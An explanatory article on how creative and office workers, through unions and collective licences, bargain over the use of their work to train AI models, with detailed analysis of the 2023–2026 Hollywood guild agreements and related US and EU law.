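# Worker consent and collective bargaining over whose work trains AI models

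## How people's work enters an AI model, and who can refuse

Companies build AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, from material that people have made. In pretraining, the first and largest of two stages, a model learns to predict text, images or sound from a very large collection, much of it copied from the web. In post-training, written rules, examples and ratings shape how the model answers and behaves. Novelists, reporters, actors, musicians, office staff and paid raters supply this material, many of them without agreeing to it. Their unions, guilds and professional bodies have begun to bargain over whether a company may train on the work at all, what it pays, and what happens to the jobs that the finished model can do.

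Who can refuse depends on how the work enters the model. Developers copy or license published work for pretraining, companies turn performances into replicas of the performer, employers record what their staff do, and raters sell their judgements for use in post-training.

### Published work and performances

A developer can copy books, articles, scripts, songs or code from the web, or pay for a training licence, which is permission to use a body of work to train a model. If anyone can refuse, it is the copyright owner, who is often not the person who created the work. In US law, what an employee creates within the scope of the job is a "work made for hire". The employer counts as its author and owns the copyright unless a written agreement provides otherwise, according to *Copyright Interests Work Made for Hire by Employee*, jury instruction guidance from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals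 court. Some commissioned work, including contributions to films, is also work made for hire if both sides agree to this in a signed document.

A staff reporter usually doesn't own the copyright in a news story, and a screenwriter usually doesn't own it in a script, so the newspaper or studio can license the work for training, or decline to, without asking the writer. A novelist or freelance photographer normally owns the copyright at first, though a publishing contract may transfer part of it. Ownership can also be divided among several people. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sony's AI research arm, gives the example of a music track, which may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and the maker of a sampled recording.

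Performers have an extra legal protection when a company makes a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. A company can build one from old recordings or from a scan made for the purpose. The studio or record label usually owns the recording, but US performers hold a right of publicity, mostly under state law, which prevents others from using their likeness commercially without permission. Other countries have comparable personality rights, and Denmark is so far the only one to have changed its copyright law to protect people's likeness against deepfakes, as Hutiri and colleagues report.

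A performer can sign away the right of publicity, and a standard contract may include a clause that does so. Since 2025 California has refused to enforce a loosely worded clause on digital replicas if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The right also protects only recognisable people, so a company that trains on a thousand actors and generates a face that resembles none of them has probably not infringed it. Artistic style also has little protection, because US copyright law has not generally treated imitating a style as infringement.

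### Recorded staff and paid raters

An employer can record keystrokes, screens, calls and documents and train a model to do the same tasks. Meta's recording of its own staff is one example. In the United States, the employer owns the machines and usually whatever staff produce on them. An employee who objects can cite a union contract, if there is one, or the few state laws that require notice of monitoring. Otherwise, the employee can quit. European employees have more protection. EU data protection law requires a lawful ground for handling personal data, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer is the one asking. Employers therefore tend to rely on their "legitimate interests", a ground that gives employees a right to object. In Germany, the works council, a body that staff elect, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor them.

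A rater is a person paid to write, label or compare model answers. The commonest form of comparison changes a model as follows.

1. The company gives the model a prompt, and the model produces two answers, A and B.
2. A rater reads both, applies the company's written guidelines and picks the better one.
3. The company collects many thousands of such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.
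4. The original model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then alters the original model's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the original model directly from the pairs. Either way, the raters' choices affect answers to questions no rater saw, so a fairly small group of people can have a large influence. They have almost no legal claim to the result, because a preference for A over B is hardly an original work that copyright would protect, and the contract normally assigns any rights to the company. A rater can refuse the task, but the company can give it to someone else or have another AI model make the comparison from written principles.

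### When training needs permission

For published work, a copyright owner's refusal has legal force only if training requires permission. In the United States, that depends on whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training as of early November 2026.

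Developers won the two best-known early rulings, both from federal judges in northern California in June 2025. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, and that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. Keeping pirated copies in a central library was not fair use, according to the judge's summary as related in Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that this part of the case was headed for trial. Anthropic later settled it.

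Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, but on much narrower grounds. He wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, and that companies will generally need to pay. The thirteen authors who sued lost because of the evidence they presented. They might well have won with evidence of "market dilution", according to the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). Market dilution means that a model can flood the market with competing books and so reduce sales of the originals, even if no single output copies any of them. The judge's remarks do not bind other courts, but later plaintiffs can use them to plan their cases.

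The first appeals court ruling went the other way, on unusual facts. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos whose writers had drawn on thousands of headnotes, the short statements of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because ROSS meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. ROSS's system only retrieved passages from existing judgments without writing anything new, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the pending suits almost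 at once.

Thomson Reuters had also used its headnotes to train its own AI search function. It owned the copyright, so it could both train on the headnotes and sue ROSS. Neither company needed permission from the editors who had written them.

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan may soon rule on chatbots in about a dozen combined suits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. In November he approved the filing of 56 outside briefs, including one supporting the plaintiffs from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the two Writers Guilds, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge in that case called the company's fair use arguments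 "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

If the developers win, a US copyright owner will have no legal way to stop a company from training on a lawfully acquired copy. A union contract alone would not prevent such training, because it binds the employer that signed it but not an AI company that scrapes the employer's website.

In the European Union, by contrast, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. This is an opt-out rule, whereas an opt-in rule would require the owner's agreement first. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable. A separate article, with no opt-out, covers research organisations and cultural institutions that mine for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also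 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations.

Many websites state their objection in robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. It began in 1994 as a courtesy, and Hutiri and colleagues collect evidence that it serves this purpose badly. The website's operator controls the file, so an illustrator whose pictures appear on other people's sites cannot edit it. Many crawlers seldom check it, and compliance falls as the instructions get stricter. Researchers found hundreds of millions of items carrying copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and text. Objecting after training does not change a model that has already learned from the work. Hutiri and colleagues conclude that opt-out amounts to "opt-in by default". That seems right for individuals, though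 a large publisher with lawyers and its own servers is in a better position.

### What a union can do that one worker cannot

Employees who own no copyright can still bargain over how their employer uses their work. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union that wins majority support in a bargaining unit, the group of workers it negotiates for, becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit, including non-members. The employer must then bargain with the union and may not bypass it by making separate deals with individual workers. Any collective agreement the union and employer sign is a binding contract that covers the whole unit.

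The employer must bargain in good faith over "mandatory subjects", which are wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but it does not have to agree. After a genuine deadlock, it may put its last offer into effect. Either side may decline to discuss other subjects, and a union may not hold up a contract to force bargaining over them.

Not every use of AI falls clearly on one side of this line. Pay for a replica and surveillance at work are fairly clearly terms of employment, but a studio's decision to license its film library to an AI developer looks more like a business choice about its own property. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer need not bargain over the decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on workers, and a studio could try to extend that reasoning to training licences. The union would reply that the licence helps to build a system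 that replaces its members.

A union can also demand information relevant to bargaining, such as which tools the employer uses to monitor staff, and the employer must supply it. A lone employee has no such right and may never learn that a licence exists. Contract disputes normally go to arbitration, where a neutral person makes a binding decision, so a worker need not pay for a lawsuit. Employees can strike, though most agreements forbid it while they are in force. An employer may not fire employees for a lawful strike over a mandatory subject of bargaining, but it may hire permanent replacements if the dispute is about pay or conditions.

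Even a writer who would never license their work to an AI company is bound by whatever training clause the union accepts.

Collective bargaining has already produced limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), a brief in a series produced with the research arm of the main US union federation. In the EU, articles 27, 28 and 31 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights cover information and consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, treats these articles as a basis for asking whether an employer has negotiated its use of AI or imposed it. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a worker cannot use it to challenge every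 decision of a private employer in court.

### Freelancers and competition law

The 1935 Act excludes independent contractors, and competition law makes it legally risky for them to organise without its protection. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade and treats each freelancer as a separate business. Congress later exempted unions, but courts have mostly confined the exemption to employees. If five hundred freelance illustrators agree on a minimum fee for training licences, that looks like price-fixing, and if they agree to refuse a developer until it pays, that looks like a boycott. Each illustrator can lawfully refuse alone, but a single refusal has little effect on a developer with millions of other pictures to choose from.

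Some workers can still negotiate as a group. Studios hire Hollywood writers and actors as employees for each production, so their unions can bargain even though the members move from job to job. Freelancers can join a collective licence, which one body sells on behalf of many rights holders, who share the fees. The two largest such bodies in US music have operated for decades under court decrees that settle competition complaints, and their members remain free to license on their own. In 2022, a federal appeals court applied unions' exemption from competition law to jockeys in Puerto Rico, whether or not they were employees, because their dispute was over pay for their labour. That reasoning may not apply to a licence for pictures drawn years ago.

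EU law used to be similar, but in 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let more of the solo self-employed bargain collectively. These are people who have no employees and live mainly by their own labour. They may bargain over working conditions if their situation is comparable to an employee's, for example because at least half their work income comes from one client, they do the same tasks alongside the client's employees, or they work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also said it would not act against collective agreements with a much stronger client, such as one with ten or more staff or annual turnover above €2 million. Most companies that buy training data or ratings would easily qualify. But the guidelines exclude people whose business consists merely of exploiting assets, which might include a freelancer who only licenses old work. The guidelines also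 do not oblige clients to negotiate.

### Representativeness and legitimacy

A further question is whether workers' consent changes a model's values. A model's values are the regular leanings in its answers on moral, political and social questions, and the priorities it acts on. Representativeness is how closely the people behind the data, or the model's answers, match a stated population. Legitimacy is whether the people who set the values had the right to do so, whether or not the values are good.

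Suppose a town wants a model to advise residents on local disputes. A company secretly copies the private messages of a perfectly representative sample of the town's adults and trains a model whose answers match the town's opinions almost exactly. The model is representative, but nobody gave the company the right to build it that way. Suppose instead that the residents vote, in a fair and open ballot, to let three retired judges decide how the model should answer. The judges have the right to set the model's values, even if its answers are far from what most residents think.

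## Training clauses in agreements for writers, actors and directors

Three Hollywood unions have some of the most detailed contract language on AI training. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and their assistants. All three bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the big studios and streaming services. They agreed their first AI terms in 2023 and new ones in 2026. Under the 2026 terms, a studio must tell the union when it sells certain training licences, but neither the union nor its members can block the sale. Advertisers have granted SAG-AFTRA a veto over training, but the studios have not.

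### What the 2023 agreements left open

Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and shut the industry down for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. The directors settled without a strike.

The writers mostly won rules about AI as a competing author. According to the WGA's (2023) summary of the terms, AI cannot write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's name for scripts, outlines and similar work, and AI output does not count as source material. A writer who rewrites an existing script normally earns less than one who writes the first draft, so without the rule a studio could generate a poor screenplay with AI and pay someone the lower rate to rewrite it. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* guide explains that this person would now count as the screenplay's first writer. A studio must also tell writers if material it gives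 them contains AI output, and it cannot make them use a tool such as ChatGPT.

The WGA and the studios did not settle whether scripts may be used to train AI. The agreement acknowledges that the law is uncertain, and each side reserved its rights, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The WGA kept the right to argue, on behalf of any writer, that the writer still holds the right to use scripts for AI training. This is much weaker than a ban, because if a studio trained on scripts, the guild would have to bring a claim and persuade an arbitrator or a judge. Its case would be awkward because studios own most scripts as works made for hire.

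The WGA also depends on the studios to act against outside AI developers. In December 2024, after *The Atlantic* reported that AI developers had trained on dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes, the guild wrote to the studios urging them to sue. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney six months later, but over pictures of their characters rather than dialogue.

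The actors' 2023 agreement included a training clause, but it only required meetings. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum that sets out the deal, committed the studios to meet the union regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for recordings used to train systems that create synthetic performers. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks or sounds human but is not recognisable as any real person. The clause covered both old and new recordings, whether a studio or an outside company did the training. It did not give the union a right to refuse or to receive payment.

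Many members had wanted a ban. SAG-AFTRA replied in its *FAQs on AI* that it could not have won one in that round, and that no other guild had won a ban or a consent requirement either. Courts and the US Copyright Office were still considering whether training needs permission, and the union said it could return to the subject if they decided that it does. The courts had still not settled the question when the unions entered the 2026 talks three years later.

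### The writers' 2026 clause

The WGA's new agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The training term is Article 72.G.2, in the memorandum of agreement that the WGA (2026) and the studios reached in April. A company that grants a "GAI License" (GAI stands for generative AI) must give the guild written notice. If the guild asks, the company must also meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The definition of a GAI License has several conditions, and each of them excludes something:

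- The company must grant a licence. A studio that trains its own model grants none, and an AI developer that copies scripts without asking doesn't have one.
- The licensee must be a "non-affiliated third party". Amazon, for example, owns a film studio and also builds AI models. If the studio gave its scripts to Amazon's AI team, the recipient would be an affiliate.
- The licence must provide for payment to the company. This excludes free licences. It also excludes a studio that hires a vendor to build a custom model, because there the studio is the one paying. A studio that exchanged scripts for cheap software might have received compensation, but the two sides could argue about that.
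- The system must be "public-facing" and "commercially available". A model that only a studio's staff can use is outside the clause. A tool sold only to film companies is commercially available but arguably not public-facing.
- The purpose must be to create new outputs. Training a system that only searches or catalogues scripts would probably not count.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers finished films. It refers to "literary material covered by this Agreement". In its summary for members, the WGA interprets this to include both scripts and the projects made from them. Developers of video models presumably want footage more than screenplays, so the difference could matter. A studio that licensed only footage might claim that it owed the writers no notice, and the guild would answer that the film embodies the script. The guild acknowledges in its summary that the contract text prevails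 if the two conflict.

The guild cannot stop a licence that meets every condition. The clause sets no fee or revenue share and does not specify what the notice must contain. It also sets no deadline for the notice, so the guild may learn of a licence only after the studio has signed it. The studio has to notify the guild but not the writers concerned, and it can insist on confidentiality before it discusses the details. A writer might therefore never find out that an AI company had trained on their script.

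The article also preserves both sides' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, so the guild can still demand information and the studios can still dispute any duty to bargain over licences.

Suppose a studio licenses 500 scripts to an outside AI company for $5 million, and the company uses them to train a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to. This is a GAI License, so the studio must notify the WGA, which can ask for a meeting. The WGA might propose that the writers receive 10% of the fee, or $500,000, which is $1,000 per script. The studio must discuss the license, but it can reject the proposal and keep the whole $5 million. If the studio never sent the notice, the WGA could presumably use the agreement's general grievance and arbitration procedure. But it would struggle to show what the writers had lost, because the clause didn't entitle them to any money.

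The studio then trains its own scriptwriting tool on the same 500 scripts. It owes the guild no notice under Article 72.G.2, because there is no licence, no outside licensee and no payment to the studio. The training would not trigger any duty to pay the writers either. The guild could raise the tool at one of the meetings on AI use that each company must hold at least twice a year on request. It could also argue that the training was unlawful, a right it reserved in 2023. Under the 2023 rules, the studio would have to tell a writer if an outline came from the tool, and could not treat that outline as source material.

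This gap seems serious because a studio would build such a tool to do some of the work it now pays writers for, whereas writing screenplays is a small part of what people do with a public chatbot.

The employment law firm Jackson Lewis describes the WGA's approach as transparency, notice and monitoring. That seems accurate, since the guild mainly gained information. This could help it in the next negotiations if by then it knows how many licences the studios have sold and at what price.

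### The actors' and directors' versions

SAG-AFTRA accepted almost the same clause in its film and television agreement, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the same conditions: a paid licence, an unaffiliated licensee and a public, commercially available system. Here the material is recorded performances, including picture and sound. The producer must again give written notice and, on request, discuss the licence and any remuneration under a confidentiality agreement.

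The actors' clause improves on their 2023 terms in one respect, because the union will now receive notice of particular deals. But the notice duty does not cover in-house training for synthetic performers, which the 2023 promise to discuss remuneration also covered.

The directors' agreement followed in June. Studios must notify the DGA if they license a director's work to train a generative system that creates new work, the Miami Herald reported. They must also meet the guild and "bargain" over any compensation due to members, according to the news story *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. The directors probably won no more than the writers and actors, because the same story calls the term consistent with what those two groups had already accepted. "Bargain" would normally be stronger than "discuss", though, because it carries the duty of good faith.

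The DGA did better on control over productions. Its guide for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), sums up the new rule as "footage is footage", meaning the director is in charge of a shot whether a camera or a computer makes it. An employer must consult the director before using generative AI in the creative elements of a picture. TheWrap reported that a studio must also disclose, while negotiating a director's employment, whether and how it will use AI on the project. The DGA (2026) also renewed its 2023 safeguard that a person must do its members' work, and employers will fund a programme to teach members AI skills. These terms protect a director's role while a film is in production, but they would not stop the studio from licensing the finished film for training.

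### A union veto in advertising

SAG-AFTRA won much stronger terms in its 2025 Commercials Contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and advertising agencies. Union summaries of the training clause differ over whose consent it requires. In spring 2025, SAG-AFTRA told members that performers' data couldn't be used to train AI "without consent", which a performer might take to mean their own. *Tentative Agreement Goes to Members for Ratification* (2025), in the union's magazine, refers to "union consent".

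The memorandum of agreement between SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the advertisers, dated 8 May 2025, covers training in paragraph A.4 of its section on generative AI. A producer may not train generative AI on performances given under the contract, or authorise anyone else to, "without consent of the Union". A performer's own consent is therefore not enough, and a performer who objects cannot block training that the union has approved.

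This clause covers most of what the film clauses omit. It applies whether a producer trains its own system or licenses the work to others, whether the licence is free or paid, and whether the system is private or public. A footnote extends the AI terms to past performances if someone trains on them after the contract took effect. The clause doesn't set a price, but a union that can refuse consent can demand payment in return for it.

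The clause is weaker once a commercial is sold to a new owner. Producers may still transfer their rights, and once they do, they are no longer responsible for compliance with the AI section. The buyer must sign an agreement to follow "all other relevant provisions" of the contract, which should include the training ban. But that agreement's extra wording on AI covers digital replicas and doesn't mention training, so a buyer might dispute that the ban applies. The union would then have to pursue the buyer, which might have no other dealings with the union.

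The advertisers may have agreed because they gave up little by accepting the veto. An advertiser makes its money from the products it advertises and probably has no plans to sell its old commercials as training data, whereas a film studio's library is one of its main assets. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), a summary for advertisers, covers pay for replicas and synthetic performers but omits the training clause, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is correct, the advertising contract shows that a workable agreement can include a union veto, but not that the studios could be persuaded to accept one.

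### Voice actors and video games

Voice actors faced the issue of AI training early because a company can build a usable copy of a voice from recordings alone. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, that let members license copies of their voices for use in video games. The company could train its system on a performer's recordings only if it paid the performer, and only for a limited time. It also needed the performer's consent before using the copied voice in a new game, and the performer could opt out of further new work.

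This agreement binds the AI developer itself, unlike the film agreements. Some voice actors still objected to it. Steve Blum, who has voiced hundreds of game characters, complained publicly that nobody he knew of in the profession had approved it.

The large game companies took longer to agree. SAG-AFTRA's game performers were on strike for almost eleven months from July 2024, mainly over AI. One issue was old recordings. In a March 2025 comparison of the two sides' proposals, SAG-AFTRA (2025) asked for the AI rules to cover every new use of a replica or of generative AI, no matter when the actor had given the original performance. Otherwise, a company with twenty years of recorded dialogue could make replicas from its archive without following the new rules.

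SAG-AFTRA kept some of its members in work by signing separate agreements with smaller developers, which it said covered more than 195 games by April 2025. The agreements also showed the large companies that other employers could accept the union's AI terms.

SAG-AFTRA members approved a new contract in July 2025, and its full text has since been published as the "2022-2028 Memorandum of Agreement", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The main AI gains the union announced were consent and disclosure rules for digital replicas, and a right for performers to suspend their consent during a strike. These rules cover copies of a particular performer, and are much easier to write and enforce than rules about training a general model.

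### Why consent to a replica is stronger

An actor has far more say over a digital replica than over training. Under the 2023 film and television agreement, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if that is later. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately, so the producer can't hide it in the standard terms. The consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the replica.

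The Commercials Contract illustrates the limits of an actor's consent to the use of her replica with an advertisement for a light yogurt. The actor agrees that her replica may appear to float, to represent the product's lightness. The producer may later show her on a magic carpet, because that fits the description, but needs her agreement again to show her meditating on a mountain. The producer may change the colour of her shirt, which ordinary editing could do, but not her hair, eyes or accent.

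The contract also requires the advertiser to pay 1.5 times the minimum session fee whenever it uses the replica for a performance that the actor would otherwise have given in person. The advertiser also owes the usual fees for showing the commercial, but can count one session fee towards them. Unless it has consent to keep the replica after the permitted period, it must delete every copy and certify the deletion in writing.

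None of this transfers easily to training. Nobody can give an actor a reasonably specific description of what a general video model will produce, because its users will decide that later. An actor can recognise her face in a commercial, but she probably can't tell whether a model learned from her films. A company can delete a replica, but to remove one actor's influence from a trained model, it may have to retrain the model without her work. When a model has learned from thousands of performances, there is no obvious way to work out how much each contributed to a scene it generates.

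The law also protects actors more against replicas than against training. An actor can invoke her right of publicity against a replica, but probably not against a model that has only learned from her acting. SAG-AFTRA explains in its FAQs that the employer owns the recordings and the replica itself, and that the consent rule is an exception the union bargained for.

The consent requirement for replicas gives actors only limited protection. When asked whether a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned, the union answered, "The short answer is yes." A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but a newcomer may not be able to. The 2023 agreement partly addresses this for background actors (extras). A producer who wants to use an extra's replica in a different film cannot ask for consent at the time of hiring, when the extra most needs the job. The consent requirement also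 doesn't cover changes that leave a performance "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".

The 2026 agreement closed several gaps in these rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents:

- A replica that a studio makes from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor, now gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene. A studio can't write a new script afterwards and claim that an alteration follows it.
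- A studio that uses a replica it did not create must pay at least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a human performance would earn them. Previously it could negotiate any fee.
- For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. The 2023 agreement let them do this without asking.
- During a strike, studios can't use a replica in any case where they need consent and the actor could refuse to work.
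- A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing.

The strike rule probably matters most to the union's bargaining power. In 2023 the union had conceded that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already agreed to that use. A studio with enough of these consents could have kept working with replicas of the striking actors.

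### Synthetic performers

Replica rules do not apply to a character that resembles no real person. The 2023 agreement required a studio to notify the union if it wanted to use a synthetic performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise have played, and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The studio needed an actor's consent only if it prompted the system with the actor's name and a facial feature, and the result had recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears of that actor. Otherwise, the studio could go ahead once it had bargained in good faith, even without an agreement.

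In 2026 the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The Association of Talent Agents explains that a studio must compare the synthetic performer with both an actor in person and a digital replica of an actor. For example, a studio would find it hard to justify a synthetic stuntman because a fall is dangerous, since a replica of a real stuntman could perform the same fall.

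The studios also committed to a schedule for notice and bargaining. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than an actor would have earned in the role. This could be a large change, because a studio that could lose only the actor's fee would risk little by using a synthetic performer and waiting for a complaint.

How well the rule works will depend on what arbitrators accept as "significant additional value". If the value has to be to the film, a studio could hardly justify using a synthetic performer only because it was cheaper. But it might argue that the savings paid for better effects, or that audiences wanted to see a famous AI character. The union expects the rule to confine AI performers to a few edge cases, according to the news story *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. No arbitrator's interpretation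 of the phrase is available yet to test that expectation.

Advertisers accepted a different arrangement, which uses cost to limit synthetic performers. Under the Commercials Contract, a producer may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. If a synthetic performer appears alongside a human principal actor, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees, plus the use fees and benefit contributions that a human in the role would have generated. The payment goes to the union's benefit plans, since there is no performer to receive it. For a commercial with only synthetic performers, the two sides must negotiate a contribution, "if any". This exception may matter more as fully generated commercials become more common.

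### Equity in the United Kingdom

Equity, the British performers' union, has been trying to win comparable terms from Pact, the trade body for independent film and television producers. The union began a campaign called "Stop AI Stealing the Show" in 2022, and wants its agreements with producers to cover training as well as replicas. In 2025 it threatened to organise a mass data protection request. UK law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds on them, and thousands of requests at once would be expensive to answer.

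That threat followed a dispute over Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that a London company had introduced a few weeks earlier. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, believed that its makers had used her image, which the company denied. Monroe had no practical way to check, which shows how hard it is for one performer to enforce a rule about training when companies don't have to disclose what they used.

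In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure better AI protections. It balloted more than 7,000 people, of whom about 75% voted, and 99% of those said yes. The ballot was indicative, which means it tested opinion and did not authorise industrial action. An actor who refused a scan because of it would have had no special protection from dismissal. When it announced the result, Equity said it would go back to Pact for an improved offer and hold a formal ballot if necessary.

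Performers can pressure a production by refusing to be scanned, because it may need the scan on a particular day. Refusing gives them less leverage over training, which a company can do years later with footage it already owns.

### The argument over the 2026 terms

The unions had asked for a share of the money from AI licences, and the studios refused. Insiders told TheWrap that the AMPTP argued that studios had not yet found a way to earn real revenue from such licences, and that it did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals. It had some evidence for this, since Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI collapsed in 2026 after OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator.

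This objection is reasonable against a fixed fee but weak against a percentage, because studios that earn nothing from licences would owe nothing under a 10% share of licensing income. The studios' refusal makes more sense as a way to keep their options open until 2030.

The unions also had reason to be careful about agreeing to a rate too early. In the 1980s they accepted a formula for videocassettes that counted only a fifth of the revenue, and that formula still applied when DVDs became a huge business.

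Critics of the 2026 terms can point out that the training clauses guarantee a letter and a meeting but do not restrict in-house training. The promise on synthetic performers describes what the studios "intend", and its main test is vague. Justine Bateman, a film-maker and former actor who had advised SAG-AFTRA on AI during the 2023 talks, made a similar criticism that year. She publicly opposed the deal, arguing that a contract allowing synthetic performers at all would help studios replace actors.

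SAG-AFTRA replied in 2023 that studios could already use synthetic performers without telling anyone, so a duty to notify and bargain was an improvement. The union also said that federal labour law limits what it can force employers to discuss, and that a ban would not bind companies with which it has no contract. In 2026 its president, Sean Astin, said the new terms were "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve". That claim is plausible for replicas and synthetic performers but not for training, because the union's own contract with advertisers has stronger training terms.

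The unions also had more urgent priorities. The WGA's health fund was running short of money, and the guild called it a key focus of the talks. The guild expects the agreement to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The AMPTP wanted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones, and was willing to be generous on health funding to get them. A union has limited leverage in any one negotiation, and writers who might lose their health cover had good reason to put it ahead of a share of licence fees that might never arrive.

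The longer term has a drawback for the unions. If the agreements contain the usual no-strike promise, the unions will be less able to strike over training until 2030, and the market for licences could change a great deal before then.

The table compares the main terms.

| Agreement and subject | Notice | Consent | Pay | Scope | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA 2026, training | Written, to the guild | Not required | Open to discussion | Paid licences to unaffiliated developers of public commercial systems | General grievance and arbitration procedure; no set penalty |
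| SAG-AFTRA film and TV 2026, training | Written, to the union | Not required | Open to discussion | As for the WGA, but for recorded performances | Arbitration; probably money damages only, as in 2023 |
| DGA 2026, training | To the guild | Not required | Open to discussion | Licences of directors' work to train systems that create new work | No special remedy announced |
| SAG-AFTRA commercials 2025, training | No separate duty, but the producer must ask first | The union's | No set price; the union can demand one | Any generative AI training by the producer or anyone it authorises; less certain after a sale | Arbitration |
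| SAG-AFTRA film and TV 2023 and 2026, replicas | Normally 48 hours before a scan | The performer's, for each described use | At least the day rate for use in another film | Identifiable performers, with exceptions for routine changes | Arbitration; money damages only |
| SAG-AFTRA commercials 2025, replicas | Normally 48 hours | The performer's, for each described use | 1.5 session fees plus use fees | Identifiable performers in commercials | Arbitration |
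| SAG-AFTRA film and TV 2026, synthetic performers | To the union, on a fixed schedule | Not required | Bargained case by case | Human roles that an actor would otherwise play | Arbitration; damages can exceed an actor's pay |

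## Training terms for journalists, authors and musicians

Journalists, authors and musicians have three main ways to act together over AI training. Staff journalists can bargain with their employer through a union, as screenwriters and actors do. Authors and songwriters, most of whom are freelance, can offer their work under a collective licence. After a developer has copied their work, copyright owners can also bring a class action, in which a few named owners sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

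The table below has two rows for collective licences, because some countries let a licence cover people who never joined the body that sells it.

| Route | Who decides | Can a dissenter leave? | Who gets the money | Does it cover future training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | The union and the employer | No, the contract covers everyone in the unit | The employer, unless the contract or the law gives staff a share | Only if it has a training clause |
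| Collective licence | The licensing body, with its members' authority | Yes, by keeping work out | Members whose work is in the licence | Yes, while the licence lasts |
| Extended collective licence | The licensing body, under rules that the state sets | Yes, by objecting | Members, and non-members if the body can find them | Yes, while the licence lasts |
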